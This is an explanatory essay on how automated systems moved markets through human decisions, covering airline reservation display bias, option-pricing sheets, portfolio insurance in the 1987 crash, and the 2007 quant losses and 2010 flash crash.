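# How automated systems have moved markets, hiring and resources through human decisions

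## What does it mean for an automated system to act through people?

An automated system is software that produces a price, score, ranking, text or trade by rule or by a learned model, without a person working out each output. Some of these systems act directly, as when a program sends an order to a stock exchange and the exchange's computers fill it. Many others have an effect only when a person acts on the output. For example, a travel agent books the flight at the top of a screen, a landlord sets a rent close to the figure a program computed, or a recruiter phones only the applicants with the highest scores. Such effects go back at least to the 1970s, when airlines put reservation terminals on travel agents' desks. Regulators, judges and economists have argued ever since about how large these effects are.

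An automated system has indirect influence when it affects an outcome through at least one human decision. With a different output, or with none, somebody would have decided differently and the result would have been different too. An output may not change the decision because the person had already made up her mind. It may also change the decision without changing the outcome, as when a recruiter calls a different applicant, who turns the job down, and the firm hires the person it would have hired anyway. Sometimes people act on a system's output and their actions become its next input, creating a feedback loop, as when this month's signed leases are used to compute next month's rents.

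This leaves out much of what people call the effect of AI on markets. When investors sell a company's shares because a rival has announced a new AI model, they are acting on news about an automated system rather than on something a system produced, so the price change is not a case of indirect influence. Indirect influence does include a price that falls because traders believed a false report written by a program, or one that falls further because people sold after programs had sold.

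### What the person in the middle is doing

A property manager whose software produces a suggested rent for each vacant flat is an approver. The suggested rent is a recommendation, meaning an output that a person may accept, change or refuse. Changing or refusing it is an override. Approvers tend to leave good records, since the software can store both the rent it computed and the rent the manager chose.

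A reader uses an automated system's output only as information and isn't asked to approve it. A house buyer, for example, might look at an online valuation, the asking price and the state of the roof before making an offer. This leaves much less of a record than an approval does, because no log ties the valuation to the offer, and the buyer may not remember the number or know that software produced it.

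Traders and managers often make decisions after automated systems have acted. When programs sell shares and the price falls, a fund manager who never saw the programs' instructions has to decide whether to buy, sell or stay out. The programs affect the price directly through their own sales and indirectly through her reaction. These effects are hard to separate because both end up in the same price. A company executive is in a similar position when she changes the firm's plans because of how automated trading has affected its shares.

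These roles overlap in real jobs. A travel agent at a reservation terminal reads a list of flights for information, but listing one flight first comes close to recommending it.

### SABRE and the order of the flights

American Airlines built SABRE with IBM to handle its own bookings. The system went into full operation in 1964, and American opened it to outside travel agents in 1976. United Air Lines had a rival system called Apollo. In *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a Seventh Circuit appeals decision on the first US rules for these systems, the judges explained that an airline developed such a system to market its own flights but had to list competitors' flights too, because no airline serves every route and few agents had more than one system. Measured by revenue, 43 percent of US travel agencies used American's system and 27 percent used United's. Computerized systems of all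 kinds handled 57 percent of airline ticket sales.

The owner of the system decided how to sort the list. The Seventh Circuit gave a hypothetical case in which a customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier has a nonstop at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, so it treats Frontier's flight as leaving at 12:30 and lists United's first. The screen still shows both true departure times, and a moderately alert agent will see that Frontier's flight is closer to what the customer asked for. But many customers don't care about 25 minutes. The screen also had room for only eight flights, so a few such adjustments could push a convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent saw only by pressing a button.

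This arrangement made one choice slightly easier than another, many thousands of times a day. The agent kept all her choices and did not have to believe anything false.

In the early 1980s, American's own analysts found that agents picked the flight on the first line more than half the time, and a flight somewhere on the first screen 92 percent of the time. Neither number measures the system's influence, because a sensibly sorted list puts the most suitable flight at the top, and an agent working from a printed timetable would often have chosen the same one. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997), a later set of federal rules, says that agents book the first flight more often partly because it is likely to suit the customer best, and partly just because it is first. The first-line figure includes both effects,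 and only the second is caused by the system.

Rival airlines were sure that the second effect was large. In late 1981 a small carrier, New York Air, started flying between La Guardia and Detroit, an important route for American. Its flights soon dropped to the bottom of the SABRE screen, its bookings fell sharply, and it cut its Detroit flights from eight a day to none. On another occasion SABRE withheld Continental's discount fares on 49 routes where Continental competed with American. In 1983 American's president, Bob Crandall, defended the preferential display of American's flights before Congress. He said that the display, and the market share that came with it, were "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system".

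The New York Air story is suggestive, but it covers only one route, and a new entrant facing a large incumbent can fail for other reasons. The order of events does not show how many passengers the airline lost because of the screen. The withheld fares are a clearer case in one respect, since an agent cannot offer a fare she cannot see.

Attempts to measure the whole effect had little success. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed them in *Airline Competition* (1986), a report for members of Congress. The dispute was over "incremental revenue" from the extra tickets an airline sold because agents used its system. A 1983 analysis done for United had concluded that equipping an agency with Apollo instead of another airline's system raised United's revenue by 13 percent. Consultants for 11 rival airlines used that figure to estimate profits of more than $500 million each for Apollo and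 SABRE from 1978 to 1990. United's own estimate for Apollo was roughly $40 million from 1978 to 1984. United argued that about half of the 13 percent was sales it had merely avoided losing to a competitor's system, and that the 1984 rules had since ended the gains. GAO agreed with the consultants that extra ticket sales should be counted and with United that the consultants had counted some of them twice, but concluded that the evidence was too weak to support any estimate.

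The 13 percent may also not be an effect of the screens at all. Officials at the Department of Transportation (1988) examined what the industry called the halo effect, the additional passenger revenue an airline receives because of its relationship with the agents who subscribe to its system. An agent who deals with American's staff every week may steer customers to American regardless of the order in which the screen lists flights. Comparing agencies that use Apollo with agencies that use another system therefore measures the combined effect of the relationship and the ranking.

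### The 1984 rules and what the airlines did next

In July 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the economic regulator of US airlines, issued rules that took effect that November. The rules barred airline-owned systems from using a carrier's identity to select or rank flights, and from charging airlines different prices for a listing. The Board had concluded that agencies and their customers could neither stop the systems from biasing displays nor offset the bias. United challenged the rules in court and lost.

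Several owners then looked for other ways to put their own flights at the top of the list. The Department of Transportation recounted that the Board's ban covered only each system's main display, so some systems added biased secondary displays. The Department later obtained agreements to stop this and wrote a ban into the rules in 1992. A subtler method was to choose a sorting rule that mentioned no airline but suited the owner's network. Apollo relied heavily on displacement time, the gap between the departure time the traveller asked for and the flight's departure time. That tended to place awkward connections through a hub above more convenient one-stop flights on a single plane, which suited Apollo's main US owners, United and US Airways, because they ran hubs. Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express, which had no hubs, complained. The 1997 rules required every display either to give single-plane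 flights a preference over connections or to make total journey time a significant factor in selecting flights.

All this effort is good evidence that the owners, who were better placed than anyone to know, believed line order sold tickets, but it doesn't show how many. The dispute continued after American and Sabre separated in 2000 and the Department of Transportation let most of the rules lapse in 2004. In 2021 American, by then a Sabre customer, sued Sabre over display bias. According to Skift (2021), American alleged that Sabre's screens displayed Delta's Comfort Plus seats more clearly than American's comparable bundles. Sabre declined to comment.

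### Agreement, refusal and the missing price

When a person and a machine arrive at the same answer, one may have followed the other, or both may have responded to the same facts. For example, when rents in a district rise, the software's figure and the property manager's price may both rise, and they would have done so even if the manager had never opened the program.

Refusal is just as ambiguous, which is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a manager would have charged $2,000 for a flat if left to herself. The software recommends $2,100. She thinks that is too high and charges $2,060. Now suppose the software company reports an acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that people follow, and counts a recommendation as followed if the final price is within 1 percent of it. One percent of $2,100 is $21, so anything from $2,079 to $2,121 counts. Her $2,060 goes down as a refusal. Yet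 the recommendation moved her $60 of the $100 that separated her own price from the software's:

(2,060 − 2,000) ÷ (2,100 − 2,000) = 0.6

The manager gave the software's recommendation 60 percent of the weight in setting the rent and her own judgement 40 percent. If she weighs every recommendation this way, a $10 increase in the software's figure adds $6 to the rent. This ratio of 0.6 is the pass-through, which measures how much the final outcome changes when the system's output changes by one unit. If several managers all set rents this way, each starting from a figure $100 below the software's, the pass-through would be 0.6 but the acceptance rate would be zero, because none of them would charge the exact rent the software recommended.

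The same test can err in the other direction. In each row below the software recommends $2,100.

| Price she would have set alone | Price she charges | Result under the 1 percent test | How far the recommendation moved her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,060 | Refused | $60 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | Refused | Nothing |
| $2,085 | $2,085 | Accepted | Nothing |
| $2,000 | $2,100 | Accepted | $100 |

The log omits the first column, so the two refusals look the same in it, and so do the two acceptances. Nobody records the price a manager would have charged without the software, and after a year or two of using it she may not know herself. Her own figure of $2,000 may be based on what the flat next door rented for last month, when she was also looking at a recommendation. If so, even the 60 percent figure is too low.

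Widening or narrowing the band that counts as acceptance changes the acceptance rate but not what happened to any tenant, so it matters who picks the definition. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, has its own. Studies of overrides also lack the missing data, since an override shows only that a person stopped short of the recommendation or went past it. Similarly, a travel agent who skips the first flight on the list and books the third has refused the top suggestion, but she has still chosen from eight flights that somebody else's sorting rule put in front of her.

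### Ways of finding the missing price

Researchers can't observe what one manager would have done without the software, but they can sometimes find a group of people who didn't have it. A natural experiment is an event that changes a system's output or availability for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so that researchers can measure its effect. Something close to one occurred when American Airlines lost its place on Expedia and Orbitz, two online travel agents, in a dispute over distribution. Economists put the lost revenue at more than $50 million. This evidence comes from a real market, but researchers have to argue that the event was unrelated to the outcome and can rarely prove it. Sabre also briefly biased its displays against American during the dispute, which makes the effect of losing the listings harder to isolate, and being absent from a website is a bigger change than appearing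 three lines lower on it.

In a randomised trial, the researcher assigns by lot who sees which output, if any. The shared facts then have no influence on who sees what, so if landlords shown a suggested rent of $2,100 charge more on average than landlords shown nothing, the local housing market cannot be the reason. But trials are often small, the participants may have little to lose, and a trial with a hundred landlords cannot show what happens once most landlords in a city use the same program and start responding to one another.

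After a crash, regulators can demand records from exchanges and brokers and reconstruct who sold what and in which order, sometimes to the second. Academics don't ordinarily have that access. These official reconstructions can establish that programs sold first and people withdrew afterwards, but not what would have happened without the programs. To learn why people acted as they did, investigators have to rely on interviews with traders, who may be protecting themselves.

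Lawsuits and regulatory proceedings bring out documents that a company would never have published. Much of what is known about display bias came from such cases. *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990), an economic analysis of the years before the 1984 rules, grew out of Continental's antitrust suit against American and United. Internal documents are strong evidence of what people in a firm knew and wanted, but weaker evidence of effects, because a sales team may exaggerate what its product does and lawyers quote the pages that help their side. In the rulemaking of the early 1990s, for example, American asked the government to reduce the weight that other companies' systems gave to total journey time when they ranked flights. The Department of Transportation noted that American's internal documents showed that ranking by journey time tended to push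 its own flights down the screen. This explains why American made the request, but not how many passengers it would have lost by being listed lower.

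## How did computed prices and hedges move markets when people placed the trades?

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike price) on or before a set date. A put option gives the right to sell. On its final date, a call with a strike price of $100 is worth $30 if the share trades at $130, and nothing if the share trades at $70. Traders in Amsterdam bought and sold such contracts in the seventeenth century, but for the next three hundred years nobody had a generally accepted way to work out what an option should cost before its final date.

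Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published one in 1973, and Robert C. Merton reached the same equation by a different route. For a call on a share that pays no dividend, the price C is

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S ÷ K) + (r + σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

S is today's share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years, r the interest rate on safe loans, and σ the volatility, meaning how widely the share's returns vary over a year. N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below x. For the one-year option above, with an interest rate of 5 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, the formula gives a price of $10.45.

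The formula also gives a hedge. N(d₁) is about 0.64 here, so if the share rises by $1, the option gains about 64 cents. Someone who sells the option and buys 0.64 of a share therefore roughly breaks even on any small move, provided she keeps adjusting her holding as the price changes. In Merton's version of the argument, a position without risk should earn no more than a safe loan, and only one option price is consistent with that.

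Four of the five inputs are easy to look up, but somebody has to estimate the volatility, and the computed price depends heavily on it. At 30 percent volatility instead of 20, the same option is worth $14.23.

### Black's price sheets

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options market, opened in the same year. Nobody could calculate the formula's prices by hand in a crowded trading pit, so Black sold printed sheets of theoretical prices. Traders carried the sheets onto the floor rolled up, with only the rows they needed showing. MacKenzie (2006), in an article on how traders used option theory, treats these sheets as the key link between the theory and trading on the floor. Some traders resisted them, according to Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, a blog summary of the research.

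*An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003), a history of the formula, describes how market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, used the sheets to compare options on the same share. Suppose a sheet lists the $100 call at $10.45 and a call with a strike of $110 at $6.04. In the pit, the first trades at $10.45 but the second trades at $7. A market maker who trusts the sheet sells the $110 call and buys some of the $100 calls to offset the risk. She is free to ignore the sheet, but if enough of her colleagues make the same trade, their selling pushes the price of the $110 call back towards $6.04.

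### Did the formula make itself true?

MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, argued that this happened on a large scale. In their account, the theory came to fit option prices because traders used it in arbitrage, as in the example above, and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because prices already followed the pattern it described. Traders could also use the model to anticipate option prices, as Brisset writes in a critique of their argument. Sociologists call a theory's effect on the thing it describes performativity.

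The gaps between the formula's prices and market prices changed as this account requires. Black and Scholes first tested their formula on the diaries of a New York broker who had recorded his customers' option contracts. The fit was only approximate, and sellers tended to get favourable prices. Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, then found that early prices on the Chicago exchange were even further from the formula than New York's had been. By the second half of the 1970s, MacKenzie reports, the Chicago gaps were too small to matter economically. Athenarium puts the gap at under 1 percent for options on share indices by 1986. The fit worsened again after the crash of October 1987. Under the formula, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility, but since 1987 they have systematically implied different ones.

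Trading also became much cheaper over those years, which could explain the convergence even if the sheets had no effect. When commissions are high, a trader may not be able to profit from two options priced out of line with each other. When commissions fall, she can, and her trades bring the prices together. Cheaper trading also brings the market closer to the formula's assumption that trading costs nothing. MacKenzie accepts that technology helped to lower costs, but he also describes changes in the market that came from the formula itself. For example, Black and Scholes had assumed unlimited borrowing, while American rules restricted buying shares with borrowed money. Regulators then let options market makers hedge entirely with borrowed money, so long as their shareholdings stayed close to the formula's hedge ratio. The assumption became true for those traders because officials had accepted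 the formula. Decades later, the exchange's lawyer recalled that the formula had also ended the old complaint that options were gambling, though this is only one man's memory of what regulators were thinking.

Another possibility is that the formula was correct and traders gradually learned to use it. MacKenzie replies that a correct formula would have kept fitting after 1987. This is a good argument against the formula being right for all time, but it may still have been about right for the calmer markets of the 1970s, and traders would then have arrived at similar prices by trial and error. The New York diaries are some evidence for this, because the prices in them roughly fit the formula even though nobody had used it to set them.

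Scholars disagree about how much using a theory must change a market before the effect is interesting. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, notes that markets are made of people's actions, so in a weak sense people "perform" any economic idea they use. The strongest claim, which MacKenzie himself calls crude, is that any formula would have come true if people with enough authority had proposed it. That is hard to believe, because a market maker whose sheet priced options far too low would have sold them cheaply, lost money when the buyers exercised them, and stopped paying for the sheets. The formula probably had to be roughly right before people's trading could bring prices into line with it. Nobody can observe how the Chicago exchange would have priced options without the sheets, and MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, concedes that judgements of this kind usually involve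 some conjecture.

### Selling by formula

If holding the right number of shares can cancel an option's risk, buying and selling shares in the right amounts can imitate an option. Portfolio insurance imitates a put option by selling shares or futures as prices fall, to keep a portfolio above a chosen floor. Vendors sold it to pension funds and other big investors in the 1980s. The vendors' computer models calculated how much of a portfolio should be in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market.

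The commercial models came from option theory, but a simpler rule with a constant multiple shows how they behaved. An investor has 100 and never wants to have less than 90. The difference, 10, is her cushion. She always keeps five times her cushion in shares, so she starts with 50 in shares and 50 in cash. If shares fall by 10 percent, her shares are worth 45, her wealth is 95 and her cushion is 5. She can now hold only 25 in shares, so she must sell 20.

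| | Value of her shares | Wealth | Cushion above 90 | Shares she may keep | Shares she must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| After a 10 percent fall | 45 | 95 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| After another 10 percent fall | 22.5 | 92.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10 |

She sells 20 whether or not she thinks shares have become cheap. One small investor can do this without noticeably moving the price. If many large investors follow similar rules, their sales may push the price down further, and every model then uses the lower price to calculate more sales. The rule also works only if she can sell as the price falls. If shares drop 22.6 percent before she has sold any, her 50 in shares becomes 38.7 and her wealth falls to 88.7, which is below the floor.

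Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, which are contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500, instead of shares. Investors could trade these futures faster and more cheaply than hundreds of separate shares, and several vendors had no access to their clients' shares. Selling futures in Chicago still lowered share prices in New York through a trade called index arbitrage. When futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares.

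### 14 to 20 October 1987

From the close on Tuesday 13 October to the close on Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 31 percent, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion. President Reagan appointed a commission under Nicholas Brady to find out what had happened. Its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) drew on exchange records of individual trades and on conversations with hundreds of market participants.

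Two announcements started the decline. On Wednesday morning the government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, which pushed up interest rates. Members of a House committee also announced a bill to remove tax benefits for financing takeovers, and the shares of takeover candidates collapsed. By then vendors were managing $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. Pension funds that bought the insurance had typically put more money into shares, believing they could sell quickly, so it had helped to push prices up before it played any part in the decline.

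The Task Force counted the insurers' daily sales. The futures percentages below exclude trades by the exchange's floor traders and trades that investigators could not assign to a type of investor.

| Date | Change in the Dow (points) | Insurers' futures sales | Share of futures sales | Insurers' share sales in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 October | −95 | $534 million | 14% | No figure |
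| Thu 15 October | −57 | $968 million | 19% | $257 million |
| Fri 16 October | −108 | $2,123 million | 26% | $566 million |
| Mon 19 October | −508 | $4,037 million | 43% | $1,748 million |
| Tue 20 October | +102 | $2,818 million | 38% | $698 million |

The table's 43 percent for Monday is the insurers' share of futures sales, excluding those by floor traders. On the New York Stock Exchange, where about $21 billion of shares changed hands that day, the insurers accounted for around 8 percent of sales. Their share of both markets combined, with floor traders included, was between 14 and 15 percent. A few firms did most of the insurers' selling, and three of them sold $2.8 billion of the futures.

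Investors who neither used the insurers' models nor saw their output still knew roughly how the models worked. They could calculate how much the insurers would have to sell after a fall of a given size, and could see that the insurers were behind on those sales. The Task Force concluded that some hedge funds, investment banks and other aggressive traders sold first, expecting to buy back at lower prices once the insurers had sold. On the Thursday, seven such institutions sold just over $800 million of shares, about 9 percent of the New York exchange's volume.

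The daily totals fit this account only loosely. In the futures market, these traders as a group bought more than they sold on Thursday, Friday and Monday. On Monday they bought $4.5 billion of futures and sold $2.6 billion, and these net purchases far outweighed their net sales of shares in New York. Some of the buying may have been the buying back that the plan called for, and daily totals would hide anyone who sold in the morning and bought in the afternoon. But the totals don't show a group pushing the market down all day.

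Computed index values also misled people on Monday morning. Many shares had not opened for trading, so the published indices still included their Friday closing prices, which made futures appear to be at a record discount. Arbitrageurs responded by entering orders to sell about $250 million of shares at whatever price they could get. The shares opened far lower, so the arbitrageurs sold for less than they had expected. From about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures to cover themselves. Futures rose, and shares then rallied for an hour. The *Final Report* (1988) of an inquiry for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the S&P 500 futures traded, also treats the opening discount as only apparent, and it found similar distortions at several other points in the two days.

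### Where people departed from the rule

In 1987, people handled the orders at almost every stage, unlike in the flash crash of 2010. A vendor's model produced a figure, an adviser passed it to the client, and somebody had to find buyers. One client followed its adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday. Over the weekend, the adviser told it to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday.

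For most of the money, though, sales fell short of what the models required. By Friday's close, the models had called for at least $12 billion in sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. The Task Force estimated that the formulas required $20 billion to $30 billion in sales over the whole episode. The sales in the table total a little under $14 billion, so the insurers made 46 to 69 percent of the required sales. We cannot attribute all of the shortfall to managers overriding their models. Some may have waited for a better price, while others tried to sell and could not find buyers, and the totals do not separate the two.

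One large client had been selling futures on Monday, but at around 10:30 it began to sell baskets of shares in New York as well. It sold 13 baskets, each worth almost $100 million, and stopped at about two o'clock. Index arbitrage slowed at around the same time because the exchange's order system was backed up. The Dow recovered to 2,000 by 2:45, then lost almost 300 points before the close. Without arbitrageurs buying them, futures were falling fast, and their huge discount to share prices put off people who might have bought shares. The client's halt may have briefly helped share prices, but the portfolio insurers who were still selling futures had fewer buyers.

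Tuesday came closest to providing a natural experiment. At 12:15 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in its index futures, which shut most of the insurers out of the market. Over the next 45 minutes the Dow rose 125 points. When futures trading resumed just after one o'clock, the insurers started selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. We would expect this if their selling was holding the market down. But the timing of the suspension depended on the state of the market, because the exchange acted after trading in many shares had stopped and in response to a rumour that the New York Stock Exchange was about to close. The suspension also stopped everyone else from selling futures, removed the futures price that had been frightening buyers away from shares, and forced anyone who wanted to buy to do so in New York. Companies were also announcing plans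 to buy back their own shares that day.

### How much of the fall came from the formulas?

Robert Shiller, an economist, sent questionnaires to investors at the time of the crash and got nearly 1,000 replies. Shiller (1987), in *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, found no news story that could explain Monday's fall. Most respondents attributed it to the psychology of other investors, and both buyers and sellers had generally thought beforehand that shares were overpriced. Many people had also decided in advance to sell if prices dropped to a certain level, with no software involved, and portfolio insurance was only a small part of this behaviour. This makes it harder to blame the models, since investors who choose a selling price themselves can add to a fall in the same way as those who use a computer.

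But a survey counts every investor equally, even though those who move more money have more effect on a crash. A few portfolio insurers would hardly show up among a thousand questionnaires, yet one of them sold $1.7 billion of shares and futures on the Monday. Shiller's evidence shows that the market would have had plenty of frightened sellers without portfolio insurance, but not how far prices would have fallen.

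Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, two finance professors whose firm sold portfolio insurance, defended it after the crash. Its defenders pointed out that the insurers sold little compared with the size of the market, which on its face is a strong argument. The $5.8 billion they sold on Monday was only about 0.2 percent of the value of all American shares, which had been worth a little over $3 trillion the week before. It is hard to see why sales of that size should cut share prices by more than a fifth.

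This argument is weak because most of those shares belonged to people who were not trading that day. The important factor was liquidity, the ease with which investors could sell without moving the price, and that depended on who was ready to buy. In New York, firms called specialists were responsible for buying when nobody else would. Each ran the market in particular shares and traded with its own money. The Task Force estimated that together they could have bought at most $3 billion of shares at the start of Monday. They actually bought just under $486 million. The $5.8 billion of selling was large compared with either figure, and the models would have required it at any price.

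The best evidence in defence of portfolio insurance comes from abroad. The finance economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that the American fall in October 1987 was among the smallest in local currency. Few of the other countries had much portfolio insurance, so a market could crash without it. London was already down 10 percent by midday on Monday, before New York opened.

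But investors abroad were watching New York. London had been closed on Friday because of a hurricane, so part of its Monday loss was a late reaction to Friday's fall in America. Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui (1988) repeated the survey with Japanese institutional investors, found that they had been thinking mainly about the drop in American share prices, and concluded that events in the United States were the proximate cause of the crash in Japan. If formula selling deepened the American fall, and that fall frightened investors in Tokyo, then Japan is not a clean example of what happens without portfolio insurance. The comparison does show that a market could crash without portfolio insurers of its own.

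Portfolio insurance did not start the decline, and a serious fall was probably coming even without it. The case against it is strongest for Monday and Tuesday, when insurers were the largest group of futures sellers apart from the exchange's floor traders and sold regardless of price in a market with few buyers. I would not put a number on the damage, and neither did the Task Force. It seems about right that bad economic news triggered the crash and the "misuse" of portfolio insurance made it worse, a middle position that Lehn attributes to a fellow scholar named Harris in a published reply to him.

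Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, reported that most programs kept their clients above the promised minimum, although many performed worse than expected. He explained that every program relied on low trading costs and on prices that moved without sudden jumps, and that the market provided neither on 19 October. If the insurers' own sales helped to cause the jumps, then people had made the model less accurate by using it. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, use that term for cases where using a model undermines its own assumptions. MacKenzie and Millo think the opposite happened with Black's price sheets, which began with the same mathematics.

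## What did people decide during crashes in automated markets?

By the 2000s, software did many of the jobs that advisers, clients and brokers had done by hand in October 1987. At some hedge funds, programs chose the shares, calculated how many to hold and sent the orders. People still decided how much money a program would trade, which settings to use and when to switch it off. Those decisions shaped four costly episodes between 2007 and 2022.

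### August 2007

Quantitative long/short funds use a program to rank shares. They buy shares near the top of the ranking and sell short those near the bottom, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. When the whole market rises or falls, gains on one set of shares roughly offset losses on the other. In the week of 6 August 2007, several of these funds suffered unprecedented losses.

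Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that the rapid sale of one or more large portfolios started the losses. The seller was probably a fund with several strategies or a bank's own trading desk. It may have sold because a lender demanded more collateral or a manager wanted to take less risk. *The quants of August* (2007), a blog summary of the paper, traces the selling to funds that were losing money in the credit markets and sold shares because they were easy to turn into cash. Many other funds held the same shares because their programs followed similar strategies. Their portfolios lost value too, and their managers had to decide whether to reduce their positions.

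Borrowing made it hard for funds to wait out a crash. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its investors' money, owns $400 million of shares and has sold short another $400 million. Its positions add up to eight times its capital. If the shares it owns fall by 1 percent and the shares it has shorted rise by 1 percent, it loses $8 million and has $92 million left. If it can hold no more than eight times its capital, its limit is now $736 million, so it must close $64 million of positions by selling shares it owns and buying back shares it has shorted. Both kinds of trade push prices further in the direction that caused the loss, so funds with similar portfolios also lose money and have to close positions.

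Khandani and Lo argued that the early losses led more funds to cut their positions on Thursday 9 August, some of them under stop-loss rules they had set in advance. On Friday the same strategies rebounded strongly. Managers who cut on Thursday therefore locked in losses that they could have partly recovered by waiting one more day. The rebound is also good evidence that forced selling caused the losses, since losses caused by bad news about the companies would probably not have reversed overnight.

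But Khandani and Lo did not have the funds' order records. They used reported hedge-fund returns and simulated a simple long/short strategy on past prices to see when it lost money. In a second paper under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to narrow down the timing. Their simulations pointed to a small sell-off between 10:45 and 11:30 on 1 August and a longer one from the open until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also inferred that market makers temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August, which would have left fewer traders to take the other side of trades. They called these findings conjectures. Losses that start and stop at particular times suggest that somebody was closing a portfolio, but they don't show who it was or whether a lender forced them to.

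### The sale of 75,000 futures

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348. The official account of this "flash crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and share regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

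SEC and CFTC staff said traders were nervous about European government debt on the day of the flash crash, according to a summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The staff focused on the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract that trades electronically in Chicago. Traders' outstanding orders to buy it fell from almost $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

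At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company. MarketWatch reported that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets.

The company chose to sell through an execution algorithm, software that splits a person's large order into many small trades, rather than ask a broker to find buyers for the whole block or have its own traders enter orders by hand. Execution algorithms can take account of price, time and trading volume. This one was programmed to target sales equal to 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order would be completed.

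With that setting, if 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If volume rises to 20,000, it sells 1,800. The rule works well when volume rises because more investors want to buy. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and then the algorithm sells faster even though there are no new buyers. Its own sales can set off some of that trading, creating a feedback loop.

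High-frequency traders did much of this passing. Their programs trade very large numbers of contracts but don't usually build up a position of more than three or four thousand. They were probably among the first buyers of the fund's contracts, and accumulated about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these. Then, in 14 seconds just before the low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then, orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

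The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. For that sale, it combined orders entered by hand with several algorithms that used price and time as well as volume. The rates below are simple averages.

| Sale | Contracts sold | Time taken | Average per minute | E-mini price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sale | First 75,000 | More than 5 hours | Under 250 | No figure |
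| 6 May, 2:32 to 2:45 | About 35,000 | 13 minutes | About 2,700 | Falling |
| 6 May, 2:45 to 2:51 | About 40,000 | About 6 minutes | Nearly 7,000 | Rising |

The earlier sale suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered, because the company sold this many contracts then without a crash. But the market was already under stress on 6 May, so a slow sale might also have done damage that afternoon.

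### Five seconds, then people

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, under a rule meant to stop a price fall from feeding on itself. When trading resumed, there were fewer sellers and more buyers, and the price steadied and then rose. Five seconds is hardly enough time for traders to discuss anything, so programs probably drove much of the early recovery. People had made the relevant decision long before, when they wrote the rule. The regulators thought the pause had helped, but we can't be certain, because it begins only when prices are collapsing, and they may have been about to recover anyway.

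The worst disruption in individual shares was still to come. Many market makers and similar firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation before trading again. Many of these systems stopped at about 2:45, and people at each firm then had to decide whether to resume trading.

Some trading firms told regulators they had suspected that the prices on their screens were data errors. Some also worried about their position limits and losses, or about whether their systems could handle so many orders. Because so many securities were falling at once, a number of firms feared that something terrible had happened that they had not yet heard about, though programs had produced much of the fall. Some firms offered to buy less or at lower prices, and a significant number left the market completely. Others went back to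 trading by hand, but could follow only a few securities because volume had risen almost tenfold.

The firms gave these reasons in interviews, but they are believable, and trading records show the missing buyers independently of what anybody said.

Meanwhile, sell orders kept coming. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a share falls to a chosen price. When there were no real buyers, some of these orders were filled at "stub quotes", the absurd prices that market makers post to satisfy a rule that they must always quote something. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had been trading at around $40 and sold for a penny. Other shares traded at $100,000. But more than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 went at prices within 10 percent of their 2:40 value.

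After the close, officials from the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60 percent above or below the 2:40 price. The decision covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. Trades at less extreme prices stood. Many market participants later complained to the regulators about the cut-off and the lack of transparency in the process behind it.

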